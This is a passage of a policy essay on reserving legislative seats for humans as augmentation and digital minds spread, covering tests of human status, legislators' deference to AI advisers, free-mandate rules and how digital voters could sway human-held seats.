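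Tomas can't check his memory implant so easily. If the software gives him a false memory of what a bill says, he will remember it as true. His consent to an update is also weaker evidence if earlier updates have shaped what he wants. Someone other than Tomas and the manufacturer would have to inspect the software, so this test takes more work to apply than a brain scan or a search of the register. But it is the only one of the four tests that excludes the digitally directed body because of what is wrong with it.

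### People already on the human roll

The easiest test to apply is whether a person was on the human roll before the change. Tomas was, so he stays on it, and nobody has to examine his brain or decide how much of him is artificial. The test also avoids the heap paradox, because no later operation affects his status.

The drafter has to choose carefully when people join the roll. If they join only at 18, a girl who receives a memory implant at ten after a head injury will already have changed when she applies. Enrolling everyone at birth would solve this for implants, but not for children whose genes were edited when they were embryos. For them, the statute should require only that they were born members of the human species, whatever the edits.

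A rule that admits everyone already enrolled but applies a stricter test to newcomers also has an ugly precedent. Blodgett-Ford recalls that the original "grandfather clauses" spared white voters the South's literacy tests by exempting descendants of men eligible to vote before 1867. Such a rule would similarly divide augmented adults into classes by the date of their operation.

Prior enrolment alone is also too loose a test. The man whose surgeons replaced his whole brain would keep his place, even if someone could now copy the replacement. An enrolled woman whose body a digital mind had taken over would also keep her place. She should, because she is the victim, but the digital mind should not be able to use her place.

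### When unaugmented people lose the vote

Unusually, Blodgett-Ford takes the danger to unaugmented people as seriously as the danger to augmented people. She defines an enhancement as any deliberate modification of a human. She calls it moderate if society still sees the person as human, and extreme if people without similar changes would doubt that the person is human. Her examples of extreme enhancement include a human brain in a robot body and a human with so many artificial parts that they look like a robot.

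She bases her predictions on the history of voting in the United States, where people in power often denied the vote to those they considered lesser. Native Americans gained the vote under federal law only in 1924, and some states barred them from voting until 1957. She expects existing discrimination to continue for moderately enhanced people and thinks extremely enhanced people would probably lose the vote. This is an argument from analogy, but it gives a reason not to write her two categories into law. A statute that excluded "extreme" cases would make a person's rights depend on how strange other voters found them.

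Unaugmented people could lose out even if no law discriminated against them. Blodgett-Ford suggests that if most voters had neural implants, a state might let people vote by implant and close polling places, which would make it hard for anyone who couldn't afford an implant to vote. Augmented people might develop languages that others could not understand. Ballots might become so long and complicated that nobody could follow them without a cognitive enhancement. Blodgett-Ford points out that people with disabilities already face such barriers. A 2020 audit found that more than 40 US states had absentee ballot applications that were not fully accessible to them.

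The same thing could happen inside a human-only chamber. Suppose that 80 of its 100 members have implants that let them read a thousand-page bill in a minute. They might set a one-hour deadline for amendments, which would seem generous to them but would shut out the other 20. Augmented candidates might also win nearly all the human seats because they debate better. A minimum reading period for every bill would be a less crude remedy than excluding augmented people. It would protect the other 20 members directly and help voters and journalists follow the debate.

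Blodgett-Ford's working hypothesis is that all humans, enhanced or not, should have a direct vote. She adds that rules are not legitimate if a group they affect had no part in making them. On that view, a country should not let a convention with only unaugmented members set a limit on augmentation, or leave the limit to a later chamber with only augmented members.

### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

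All four tests assume that officials can tell the person from the device. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged that assumption in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, and goes too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto, because his notebook plays the same role as her memory.

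Clark and Chalmers argue that a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts when it happens outside. Otto's notebook qualifies because he does more than carry it: he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what it says. He also put the information there because he had accepted it earlier, though they were less sure that this last condition was necessary.

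If they are right, Tomas's outside computer can be as much a part of him as his hippocampus, and taking it away would be more like injuring him than confiscating his property. The argument also applies to Grace's AI adviser, which is always on her phone, answers at once, and has her complete trust. A law that restricts Tomas's device because it is inside his skull but ignores Grace's because it is in her pocket would treat similar things differently.

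Automatic trust is one of the conditions for a tool to be part of someone's mind, so the less Grace questions her adviser, the stronger her claim that its decisions are her own. This is awkward for anyone worried about deference. The condition about earlier acceptance partly addresses the problem, because Grace has never considered the adviser's view of a bill published this morning, whereas Otto once accepted each address in his notebook.

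Critics reply that depending on a tool does not make it part of the mind. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa say that assuming it does is a mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. A thermostat affects a boiler without being part of it, and a notebook can likewise affect Otto's thinking without doing any of it. They add that marks in a notebook have meaning only by convention, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. Robert Rupert argues that human memory also has quirks that notebooks lack. For example, people tend to remember a word better if they came up with it themselves, but a notebook stores every word equally well.

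The objection is convincing about Otto's notebook, but it gives a drafter no reason to draw the line at the skull. Adams and Aizawa allow that thinking could in principle extend outside the head. By their standard, a chip inside Tomas's head that only stored text would be no more a part of his mind than the notebook is of Otto's. Both sides therefore agree that a device's location does not settle whether it thinks. The legislature does not need to resolve the rest of the dispute, because someone else can control a device even if it is part of a person's mind. A company that can rewrite Otto's notebook can change where he goes, whether or not the notebook is part of his mind.

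### Matching the tests to the purposes

A country that reserves seats for humans to protect bodily needs doesn't have to limit augmentation, since Tomas gets hungry whatever is implanted in his head. Even a human brain in a robot body would need oxygen and sugar, although a statute that required a whole living body would exclude it. The exception is a digitally directed body, because the mind that casts the votes doesn't feel the body's needs. The country should therefore add a rule against outside control.

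Prior enrolment fits seats meant to enforce a bargain, because it shows whom the bargain covered. It also fits seats meant to preserve humanity as a community, provided people join the roll at birth. Communities do not usually expel members for having surgery, and one that did would soon have to decide whether hearing aids were also grounds for expulsion.

To stop copyable minds from outvoting others, a country needs both prior enrolment and a test of outside control. Enrolment limits Tomas to one place however many times somebody copies his software. The control test stops one digital mind from holding twenty seats by using the bodies of twenty enrolled people.

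Of the four tests, only outside control serves the purpose of keeping some judgement independent of AI developers. It should apply to seat-holders but not to ordinary voters. Inspecting the software of a hundred members is feasible, but inspecting the software of ten million voters would be hugely intrusive and give officials a pretext to disenfranchise disabled people.

Neither a percentage test nor a switch-off test is the best choice for any of the purposes. A statute could say that nobody loses their place on the human roll because of a change to their body or brain, and that no seat-holder may use a system that someone else can steer without the seat-holder's consent. To satisfy Article 29, the second rule has to cover external software as well as implants, since otherwise it would burden Tomas but not Grace. If a seat-holder's device fails this rule, the first remedy should be to give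 the seat-holder the keys that control it, and Tomas should lose his seat only if he refuses them.

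## Legislators who rely on AI advisers: where help becomes delegation

Grace would satisfy the rule on outside control if she held the keys to her AI adviser and nobody could change its software without her consent, but she could still vote exactly as it recommended. A drafter who wants human members to judge for themselves has to decide when advice becomes delegation. Legislators already use AI enough to provide some evidence on that question.

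### AI-written text in the British and Swedish parliaments

For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built one detector for the UK Parliament and another for Sweden's. For each country, they took 1,400 texts from before chatbots were widely available. They had an AI model summarise each text and then write a new one from the summary, as a busy politician might ask it to do with a few notes. From the human and AI versions, each detector learned weights for how strongly particular words and word pairs suggest AI writing. It classifies a passage by adding up these weights. Anyone can inspect them, so an accused member could see the grounds for the accusation.

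The UK detector classified 95% of new paragraphs correctly and wrongly flagged 6.2% of human-written ones. The Swedish detector classified 97% correctly and wrongly flagged 4.3% of human-written ones. The researchers therefore excluded short paragraphs and those for which the detector gave an uncertain result when they analysed recent texts.

In Sweden, the detector found at least one AI-written paragraph in 1.0% of motions from the 2021–22 session, which ended before the release of ChatGPT, and in 9.4% by 2025–26. The UK figure rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 15.5% in the first four months of 2026. The earliest figures are almost certainly false alarms. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the latest figures would fall to roughly 8.5% for Sweden and 13% for the UK. Applied to whole texts, the detectors flagged 6.5% of the latest Swedish motions and 2.1% of the latest UK texts, and each made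 only one mistake on texts from the first period.

Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* (2026) puts the latest Swedish total at about 300 of 3,000 motions written with AI help. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) reports AI-assisted content in 243 of about 4,200 UK texts. The UK texts are written statements, although both press releases call them motions. Ministers usually make these statements and civil servants often draft them, so the UK figures may reflect AI use by government departments more than by members of parliament.

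Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for the names of chatbots and related words, read every match, and found no disclosure of AI use. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool's name and version, but this advice is not binding.

An AI-text detector can show that a chatbot probably wrote a paragraph of a motion, but not who decided what the motion should ask for. A Swedish member who has wanted a new railway for ten years loses no independence by having a chatbot write the motion. Some British MPs object even to that kind of help. Tom Tugendhat noticed Americanisms in colleagues' speeches and warned them not to outsource their speeches to ChatGPT, according to Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*. Another MP told PoliticsHome that she would keep AI away from constituents'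 cases but could see a use for it in press releases. She thought members were tempted to use AI because the public expects more of them than their offices can deliver.

### Chatbots in the US Congress

In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to a defence bill. Its summary included a time-stamp and the words "Claude responded" because a staff member had pasted in a chatbot's answer without cleaning it up. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* reports that this broke no House rule. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are in use. Staff use chatbots to draft amendments and speeches, and one subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses and questions for a hearing. In South Dakota, where state legislators have no full-time staff, Senator Amber Hulse uses AI for almost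 everything, including policy research and writing legislation.

House guidance forbids staff from giving chatbots sensitive information about constituents, making deepfakes, or using AI to make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. Most of the staff the newspaper interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody it asked could name anyone the House or Senate had disciplined for breaking them. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office is stricter. Her staff must take AI training and may not use AI to generate final products such as speeches, and the office makes unannounced checks.

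The ban on using AI to finalise legislation comes closest of these rules to limiting delegation, but it covers the text of a bill and not the vote. A member could comply by having a human proofread the bill, and still ask a chatbot whether to support it.

In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of every bill from the last two Congresses through a commercial detector, which classified 25% of the documents from the latest three months as AI-generated. Most of the AI-written text was in "extensions of remarks", where members publish congratulations and commentary without delivering them. The detector judged 26% of these to be largely AI-written, compared with about 3% of floor speeches. AI-written texts were more socially progressive, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. But among bills, the difference seemed to come from resolutions rather than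 substantive legislation, and Decker found no effect on policy. These results are mildly reassuring about drafting, but they don't show whether senators ask chatbots how to vote, since that advice may never appear in a published text.

### Gaitana IA

On 8 March 2026, Colombians could vote for a candidate listed on the ballot as "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence. The campaign's public face was Gaitana, a blue-skinned avatar named after a 16th-century rebel leader. Colombian law does not allow non-human candidates, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race*, so two humans stood instead. Carlos Redondo, a Zenú engineer who created the system, ran for the Senate. An Emberá Katío sociologist, whom reports call either Luz or Alba Rincón, ran for the House of Representatives. Both sought seats reserved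 for Indigenous people.

Colombia's constitution also requires a candidate for an Indigenous Senate seat to have held traditional authority in their community or led an Indigenous organisation, and to have a certificate proving it. These rules establish who the candidate is but do not cover how they will decide their votes.

Accounts differ on how much the AI would have decided. According to Ynetnews' *AI enters politics*, Redondo and Rincón would have acted on Gaitana's directives. The system would have turned a 200-page bill, for example, into five infographics, shown them to a community of more than 10,000 people, sorted their responses into yes and no, and voted with the majority. The Living Library reproduces a report in which Redondo said he and Rincón would "defer to the digital platform to seek consensus from their communities" on all legislative matters.

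Natalia Aase, a co-founder of the project, described it more modestly to Acosta (2026, *Gaitana IA*). She said that humans led the project, that the people holding the seats would decide the direction of proposed laws, and that Gaitana was "not a generative AI" but a tool that organised what users submitted. At least 100 people would have had to approve each decision.

Even on the strongest account, a majority of users, not the software, would have decided each vote. Online voting of this kind does not need AI. In 2002 a small party called Demoex won a seat on the council of Vallentuna, near Stockholm, and its councillor voted according to the results of online polls. Gaitana added software that presented the bill to the people voting on it. If a bill funded rural clinics on page 3 and opened Indigenous land to mining on page 140, the result could depend on whether the mining appeared in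 one of the five infographics. Making those infographics automatically would seem to require a generative model, which is hard to reconcile with Aase's description.

The candidates won fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2% of the vote for the Indigenous seat, and neither was elected. Acosta takes this as a sign that many people remain sceptical. The ballot rules may also have kept the vote low. Colombia's election authority, the Registraduría, let each voter choose either the national Senate ballot or the Indigenous one, so anyone who voted for Redondo had to give up their vote in the main Senate contest.

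If the two had won, officials would have seen two eligible humans take their seats. Under a rule that covers only who holds the seat, officials cannot distinguish a member who consults a platform from a front person, who meets the definition and holds the seat while another party decides the votes. Some members of Colombia's Congress use AI with less publicity. Pulzo's *Congresistas de Colombia usan inteligencia artificial para redactar proposición legislativa* (2026) reports an ethics dispute after some of them used ChatGPT to draft a motion.

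### The Krell amendment in California

NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) reports that Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, plans to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Legislators could still use AI to research, compile, compare and summarise laws, and the amendment would not completely ban AI from drafting. Two-thirds of each house would have to approve it before it went to the voters.

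The rule would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. Krell did not explain to NPR who would decide whether that had happened, or how. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said such a rule needs to be precise about what cannot be used and by whom.

It isn't obvious whose judgement would count. Humans made the decision if all 120 California legislators studied a bill before voting, even if a chatbot wrote every word of it. But if 41 of the 80 Assembly members voted for a human-written bill only because their AI advisers recommended it, AI arguably decided the Assembly's vote. The amendment would also have to specify what happens if just one of the 41 voted for it only for that reason.

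Delegation would also be difficult to prove. Records of a member's conversations with a chatbot might show what it recommended, but not whether the member already agreed. Since *Sherman v. Story* (1866), California's courts have also refused to look for defects in how the legislature passed a properly certified statute. The amendment would probably have to override that rule.

Invalidating a law because a legislator delegated their vote to an AI would harm the people who relied on it, such as tenants whose rent it had capped, while the legislator kept the seat. It would also give the losing side a reason to challenge every close vote. A member who opposed a bill could even vote for it on a chatbot's advice, then confess to have the law struck down.

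France dealt with a similar problem when deputies used to turn the voting keys of absent colleagues, although its constitution makes a member's vote personal. In 1987 the Constitutional Council held that this would invalidate a law only if someone showed both that a vote had gone against the absent member's own opinion and that the majority had depended on it. California could adopt the same conditions to protect most laws from challenge, but the first would hardly ever be met, because someone who trusts an AI adviser usually comes to share its opinion.

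### Measuring deference

Deference can be defined more exactly:

Deference = P(votes yes | advised yes) − P(votes yes | advised no)

The first term is the probability a member votes for a bill when the adviser recommends it, and the second is the probability she votes for it when the adviser opposes it. A score of 0 means the advice makes no difference, and a score of 1 means she always follows it.

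Suppose Grace votes yes 90% of the time when her adviser recommends yes and 15% of the time when it recommends no. Her deference is the difference between these rates, 0.75. For her colleague Luis the rates are 55% and 45%, so his deference is 0.10. Both agree with their advisers more often than not, but only Grace's votes depend heavily on the advice.

A legislator who agrees with her AI adviser more often than a colleague agrees with his may still delegate less. Mei and her adviser both support nearly every bill because most bills in her chamber are routine, so they would usually agree even if she made every decision herself.

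| Member | Share of bills the adviser recommends | Votes yes when advised yes | Votes yes when advised no | Agreement with adviser | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 50% | 90% | 15% | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| Luis | 50% | 55% | 45% | 55% | 0.10 |
| Mei | 95% | 95% | 93% | 90.6% | 0.02 |

Mei agrees with her adviser more often than Grace does, although the advice hardly affects her.

Voting records alone are not enough to estimate these probabilities. A member who never opened the adviser but shared its politics would vote for most of the bills it favoured and against most of those it opposed, so her record might look just like Grace's. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator interviewed in McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, worries that chatbots tend to validate their users' opinions. If an adviser always told Grace what she already thought, its advice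 would match all her votes without influencing them.

To measure deference properly, a researcher has to change the advice while keeping the bills the same. Nobody should give legislators random advice on real bills, so the researcher could use mock bills and toss a coin to choose each recommendation. With 100 mock bills, half recommended and half opposed, the margin of error would be about 0.13 for Grace and 0.20 for Luis, so the test could not show that Luis deferred at all. Grace might also be more careful than usual because she knew it was a test. The researcher could use real bills by recording her view before and after she saw the advice, but making up her mind first might reduce her deference.

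A member can get a high score and still be thinking for herself. If the adviser finds a drafting error that would cut off hospital funding, Grace should change her vote. A useful test would therefore include both good and bad advice, because a member who checks the advice should follow the good more often than the bad.

Grace might also have given the adviser her own principles and asked it to apply them. Following its advice would then be more like keeping to her own plan. The researcher would check whether the recommendations changed when Grace altered her principles, and whether they changed when the developer updated the model. A member who always did the opposite of what the adviser recommended would have a score of −1, and whoever controlled the adviser could steer her as easily as a member who always followed it.

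### Experiments with wrong advice

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tests how readily people accept an AI system's answers in place of their own reasoning. The study comprised three experiments with 1,372 participants and about 10,000 trials, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Participants worked on problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

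Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. The researchers had set the chatbot to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one, without telling the participants who used it (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people who worked alone were right about 46% of the time. With a chatbot available, accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right and about 31% when it was wrong. Participants consulted it on more than half of the trials in the first experiment. When they did, they followed over 90% of its correct advice and about 80% of its wrong advice, so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad.

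Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave then put participants under time pressure in one experiment, and in another paid them for correct answers and gave them feedback. Both changed how well people did overall, but wrong advice still reduced accuracy. People were more likely to follow the chatbot if they trusted AI more, got less enjoyment from thinking, or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability.

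Legislators would probably defer to AI less than the participants in this experiment did. The participants had no political commitments about the price of a ball, whereas a member who has campaigned against a tax for ten years will be harder to persuade. The participants who opened the chatbot may also have been the ones who were stuck. But a legislator who reaches the 900th clause of a technical bill late at night may be in much the same position.

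Expertise makes people less likely to be misled by wrong AI advice, but it doesn't fully protect them. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI system's suggestions. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

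It is less clear that people defer to AI more than to a human. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants, the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no evidence that people were more inclined to follow the algorithm. People sometimes stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than they are. A rule meant to eliminate deference would therefore make members ignore some good advice.

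### Whether AI advice differs from party whips, staff and lobbyists

Legislators have always deferred to other people. Staff write many of their bills, and lobbyists write others that members adopt almost unchanged. In 2019 an investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that over eight years American state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 of them had become law. Many British MPs vote with their party whips in nearly every division, and some would have voted the other way if the whips had told them to. If Grace's 0.75 disqualified her, many of these members would be disqualified too.

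A defender of a special rule for AI can point out that voters know about the party. Its name is on the ballot, it publishes a manifesto, and they can punish it at the next election. Members also influence their party, since whips will often change a bill if enough of them threaten to rebel. The Washington Post notes that a member can summon or fire a speechwriter, whereas chatbots come from companies that Congress is supposed to regulate. If many members share one adviser, a fault in it could change all their votes at once.

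But a party could run its own AI adviser, publish the adviser's instructions, and revise them when members objected. Following that adviser would be much like following the party whip. An adviser whose recommendations were public might even be less worrying than a lobbyist working in private.

The objection therefore holds for most purposes that human seats might serve. The exception is keeping some judgement independent of AI developers, because even the strictest party whip does not by itself give a developer any votes.

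### Where the public draws the line

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) analyses complete answers to a November 2024 survey from 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. Respondents rated two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
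| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

People in both countries distinguished assistance from delegation, but UK respondents did so far more sharply. Nearly four in five UK respondents gave delegation the lowest possible score, and almost half gave assistance that score too. UK graduates were more favourable than others to assistance and less favourable to delegation. Support for both uses was higher among people who thought AI was beneficial and lower among those who were afraid of it.

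The averages suggest that many people would be stricter than Krell, who is content for legislators to use AI for research. However, respondents had to judge "better decisions" without any examples, and someone who rejects an AI that recommends votes may not mind one that searches old statutes. The survey is also two years old, but more recent evidence does not suggest much enthusiasm for delegation. Edinburgh Napier University cites a UK government survey from June 2026 in which only 4% of respondents would trust AI to make decisions in government. In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, faced a public backlash after he cited an answer from Google's Gemini to support his position on who should attend cabinet meetings.

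### Disclosure and reasons given in person

The mildest remedy is disclosure. If members only have to declare that they used AI, nearly all of them may soon do so, and voters will learn little. It would be more useful to publish which AI adviser each member consulted on each bill, who developed the adviser, and what it recommended. Voters could then see how often a member voted against the advice. This would only measure agreement, but it would help a journalist notice if a member's votes changed whenever the developer updated the model.

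Detectors are too unreliable to enforce such a rule on their own. At the Swedish false-alarm rate of about 1%, a detector would wrongly flag about 30 of 3,000 human-written motions as AI-written. Officials could treat a positive result as a reason to ask questions, but they would need other evidence before punishing anyone.

A chamber could also ask members to explain their votes in person. Each month it might choose two of Grace's recent votes at random and let opponents question her for ten minutes without her adviser. Members who need a speech implant or a synthetic voice would keep it, since the questions are meant to test whether they understand the bill. Grace could memorise reasons her adviser wrote, but she would have to understand them well enough to answer objections.

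Good answers would not prove that the reasons Grace gave had determined her vote. Before Sweden's 2010 election, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg surveyed voters on political issues and secretly altered some of their answers. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and many went on to argue for positions they had not chosen. Grace might just as sincerely defend a decision her adviser had made. Questioning her would still be worthwhile, because she would have to study the bill and voters would have her explanation on record.

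### The free mandate in Germany and France

Many constitutions already protect legislators from instructions, a principle lawyers call the free mandate. Under Article 38 of Germany's Basic Law, members of the Bundestag represent the whole people, are not bound by orders or instructions, and are responsible only to their conscience. Article 27 of the French constitution voids any binding mandate and makes a member's right to vote personal. A member may delegate the vote only in exceptional cases, and only to another member.

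Under either constitution, Redondo could have told voters that he would follow Gaitana, but nobody could have forced him to keep his word. A contract that fined him for disobeying the platform would be void. Italy, which also has a free mandate, has come close to testing this. In 2018 the Five Star Movement adopted rules requiring members of parliament who left its group to pay €100,000, but many lawyers doubted that a court would enforce the rules.

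Legislators with a free mandate may still follow instructions voluntarily. A German party can expel a rebel from its parliamentary group but cannot take away the seat, and most members vote with their party anyway. A ban on binding promises would likewise leave Grace free to accept every recommendation, but it would protect her ability to stop, for example if someone hacked the adviser or it began to recommend things she found wrong.

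A clause for human seats could apply the same principle to software. It could void any agreement that penalised a seat-holder for departing from an AI adviser's recommendation. It could also require her to cast each vote herself, so that she could not connect the adviser directly to the voting system. Neither rule would require officials to judge how well she thinks.

Seats meant to keep some judgement independent of AI developers need more than this. The chamber could let members in these seats use AI for research and summaries but forbid them from asking it how to vote. A biased summary could still influence them, so the chamber might also employ human staff to summarise major bills. Some members would break the rule in private, as congressional staff already do with weaker rules, but those who wanted to comply would know what it required.

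### When to remove a member

Removal is the harshest remedy and the easiest to abuse, because a majority could use it against members it disliked. Removing a member for relying too much on advice also conflicts with the free mandate, since a court would have to examine how she had used her conscience. The evidence would also be poor, because with a margin of error of 0.13, a test score of 0.75 could not reliably show whether Grace was above or below a legal limit of 0.70.

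A chamber should therefore remove members only for conduct that documents or computer records can prove. Examples are signing a secret contract to follow a system, taking money to do so, or connecting an adviser to the voting system. Refusing to take the keys to an adviser that somebody else controls could also count. If Grace only trusts her adviser too much, voters can replace her at the next election.

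## How digital minds could influence seats that humans hold

A chamber can cope with one member who trusts her AI adviser as much as Grace does. It has a bigger problem if twenty members trust the same adviser, if digital voters choose which humans win the seats, or if the winners take orders from someone else. Every seat-holder could pass a DNA test in all three cases. Existing reserved seats provide decades of evidence about outside voters and about members who act as fronts for others. Shared AI advisers are newer, but their effect on a chamber is easy to calculate.

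### Restricting the voters or restricting the candidates

In New Zealand's seven Māori electorates, only people on the Māori roll may vote but anyone may stand, according to The Spinoff's *The Māori seats explained*. A candidate must be a citizen and a registered elector but, under the Electoral Commission's *Candidate Nomination Form*, need not be registered in the electorate they are contesting. Someone with no Māori ancestry could therefore win one of these seats if Māori voters chose them, but the voters have kept electing Māori members.

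India reserves 84 of the 543 seats in the lower house of its parliament for the Scheduled Castes, also called Dalits, whom other Hindus used to treat as untouchable. Only Dalits may stand for these seats, but everyone in the constituencies may vote, and Dalits are a minority in almost all of them. Even if every candidate's caste certificate is genuine, other castes usually have enough votes to choose the winner.

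This arrangement goes back to the Poona Pact of 1932. The British government had announced that Dalits would elect some representatives in separate electorates. Gandhi, who was in prison near Poona, believed this would permanently divide Hindus and began a fast to the death. B. R. Ambedkar, the leading Dalit politician, wanted separate electorates but gave way four days later. The pact raised the number of reserved seats in the provincial legislatures from 71 to 148, but Dalits would only pick four candidates for each seat in a primary. The general electorate would then choose one of the four.

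Ambedkar came to see the pact as a defeat. In *What Congress and Gandhi Have Done to the Untouchables* (1945), he complained that joint electorates let caste Hindus pick Dalits who would obey them. The primary was a weak safeguard, because the candidate who came fourth among Dalits could still win with everyone else's votes. In the 1937 elections, 78 of the 151 seats reserved for Dalits went to the Congress party, which Ambedkar considered a party of caste Hindus. Kanshi Ram, who later founded a successful Dalit-led party, made the same complaint in *The Chamcha Age* (1982), which takes its title from a Hindi word for a stooge.

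Congress also had sincere Dalit supporters, so its victories don't prove that the winners were stooges. Research on what Dalit legislators achieve is mixed. Rohini Pande (2003) found that Indian states with more reserved seats for Dalits also set aside more government jobs for them. Francesca Jensenius (2015) compared reserved constituencies with similar unreserved ones and found that about 30 years of reservation had made almost no difference to Dalits' literacy, employment or access to village amenities. One would expect this result if members who depend mostly on other castes' votes behave like other local politicians.

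### Željko Komšić and Bosnia's Croat seat

Bosnia and Herzegovina has a three-member presidency, with one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. Voters in the Federation, one of the country's two main regions, elect the Bosniak and the Croat. Each voter may vote in only one of these contests, but can choose either regardless of their own ethnicity.

Željko Komšić, a Croat who has always run for multi-ethnic parties, won the Croat seat four times between 2006 and 2022. He did best in places where few Croats live, and most observers attribute his victories to Bosniak votes. In 2018 he received about 225,000 votes, against 155,000 for Dragan Čović, the leader of the main Croat party. Thousands of Croats then marched in Mostar to say that Komšić was not their president.

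Nobody had broken a rule, since Komšić is a Croat, and his supporters say a head of state should appeal to citizens of every background. But it matters a great deal which Croat holds the seat, because each member of the presidency can contest a decision as damaging to a vital interest. A member whom most Croats voted against may not use that power when they want him to.

### Digital voters and human candidates

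It would be easier for digital minds to influence human-held seats than it is for Bosniaks to influence the Croat seat in Bosnia's presidency. A Bosniak who votes in the Croat contest gives up their vote for the Bosniak member, but digital minds that could vote for every seat in the legislature would not have to make that choice.

Suppose that 100,000 humans and 900,000 digital minds vote for a human seat, and that both candidates are human. Ruth wins 80% of the human vote, and Paul wins 55% of the digital vote. Paul wins the seat by 515,000 votes to 485,000, although only one human in five voted for him. This could happen without the digital voters organising or wishing humans any harm, for example if they preferred Paul's views on electricity prices.

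A country that wants the seats to protect humans should therefore worry more about who can vote than about who can stand for election. If only humans could vote but anyone could stand, voters might choose Ana's upload, but they could also vote her out. If digital minds could vote too, humans could no longer make either choice on their own.

There are compromises between the two systems. When India was drafting its constitution in 1947, S. Nagappa, a Dalit member of the Constituent Assembly, proposed that nobody should win a reserved seat without at least 35% of the Dalit vote. He withdrew the proposal after the Congress leader Vallabhbhai Patel opposed it. A similar threshold would have stopped Paul, and officials could apply it by counting human and digital ballots separately. They would also need a rule for elections in which the leading candidate fell short of the threshold. Another option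 is to reverse the order of the Poona system, so that everyone helps choose the shortlist and only humans vote in the final round.

Restricting the electorate to humans also has a drawback, because candidates who need only human votes might compete to be the most hostile to digital minds. Donald Horowitz, a political scientist who studies divided societies, argues that politicians become more moderate when they need votes from other ethnic groups, and Gandhi objected to separate electorates on similar grounds. Such hostility would be a serious problem if the seat-holders could veto every bill, but less so if their powers covered only matters such as food and air, because they would then have to bargain with digital members over everything else.

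Even if only humans could vote, digital minds might control who stands. In New Zealand, an independent candidate needs nominations from two voters enrolled in the electorate, but according to the Electoral Commission's *Becoming a candidate in the 2026 General Election*, a registered party's secretary can nominate all its candidates at once. If most members of every large party were digital, they could choose nearly all the serious candidates for the human seats. Requiring every candidate, including party candidates, to collect a few hundred signatures from people on the human roll would give humans some control over who stands.

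Money could also affect enrolment. Only about half of eligible Māori voters are on the Māori roll, and The Spinoff estimates that the number of Māori seats would roughly double, to 13 or 14, if they all joined. New Zealand has just made it an offence to improperly influence people's choice of roll by paying them, according to the Electoral Commission's *Third Party Handbook 2026 General Election*. If the number of human seats depended on how many people enrolled, a rich digital mind could reduce the number of seats by paying humans to stay off the roll. Fixing the number of seats would remove that incentive.

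Finally, voters who can't vote for a reserved seat may still be able to abolish it. New Zealand's general electorates have special constitutional protection but the Māori ones do not, so an ordinary majority in parliament could end them. Outsiders decided how many there were from the beginning: according to Te Ara, the country's official encyclopaedia, each Māori seat represented 12,500 people in 1867 and each European seat about 3,500. Oliver (2026), in *David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum*, reports that Seymour, who leads the ACT party, may demand a vote on abolition in the current coalition talks. Māori are less than a fifth of the population and could lose such a vote even if they were united. The talks could go either way, because ACT and its two partners won exactly half of the 130 seats in parliament, as MacManus (2026) explains in *The final 2026 election results are in,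 but who actually won?*

Human seats would need the consent of human voters before anyone could abolish them or transfer their powers.

### Twenty members with one adviser

Suppose a human-only chamber has 101 members, each voting independently with an even chance of voting yes or no. A member is on the winning side if at least 50 of the other 100 agree with her, which happens about 54% of the time.

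Now suppose that *b* members always follow the same AI adviser. They win if at least 51 − *b* of the other 101 − *b* members happen to vote the same way:

P(bloc wins) = P(X ≥ 51 − *b*), where X ~ Binomial(101 − *b*, ½)

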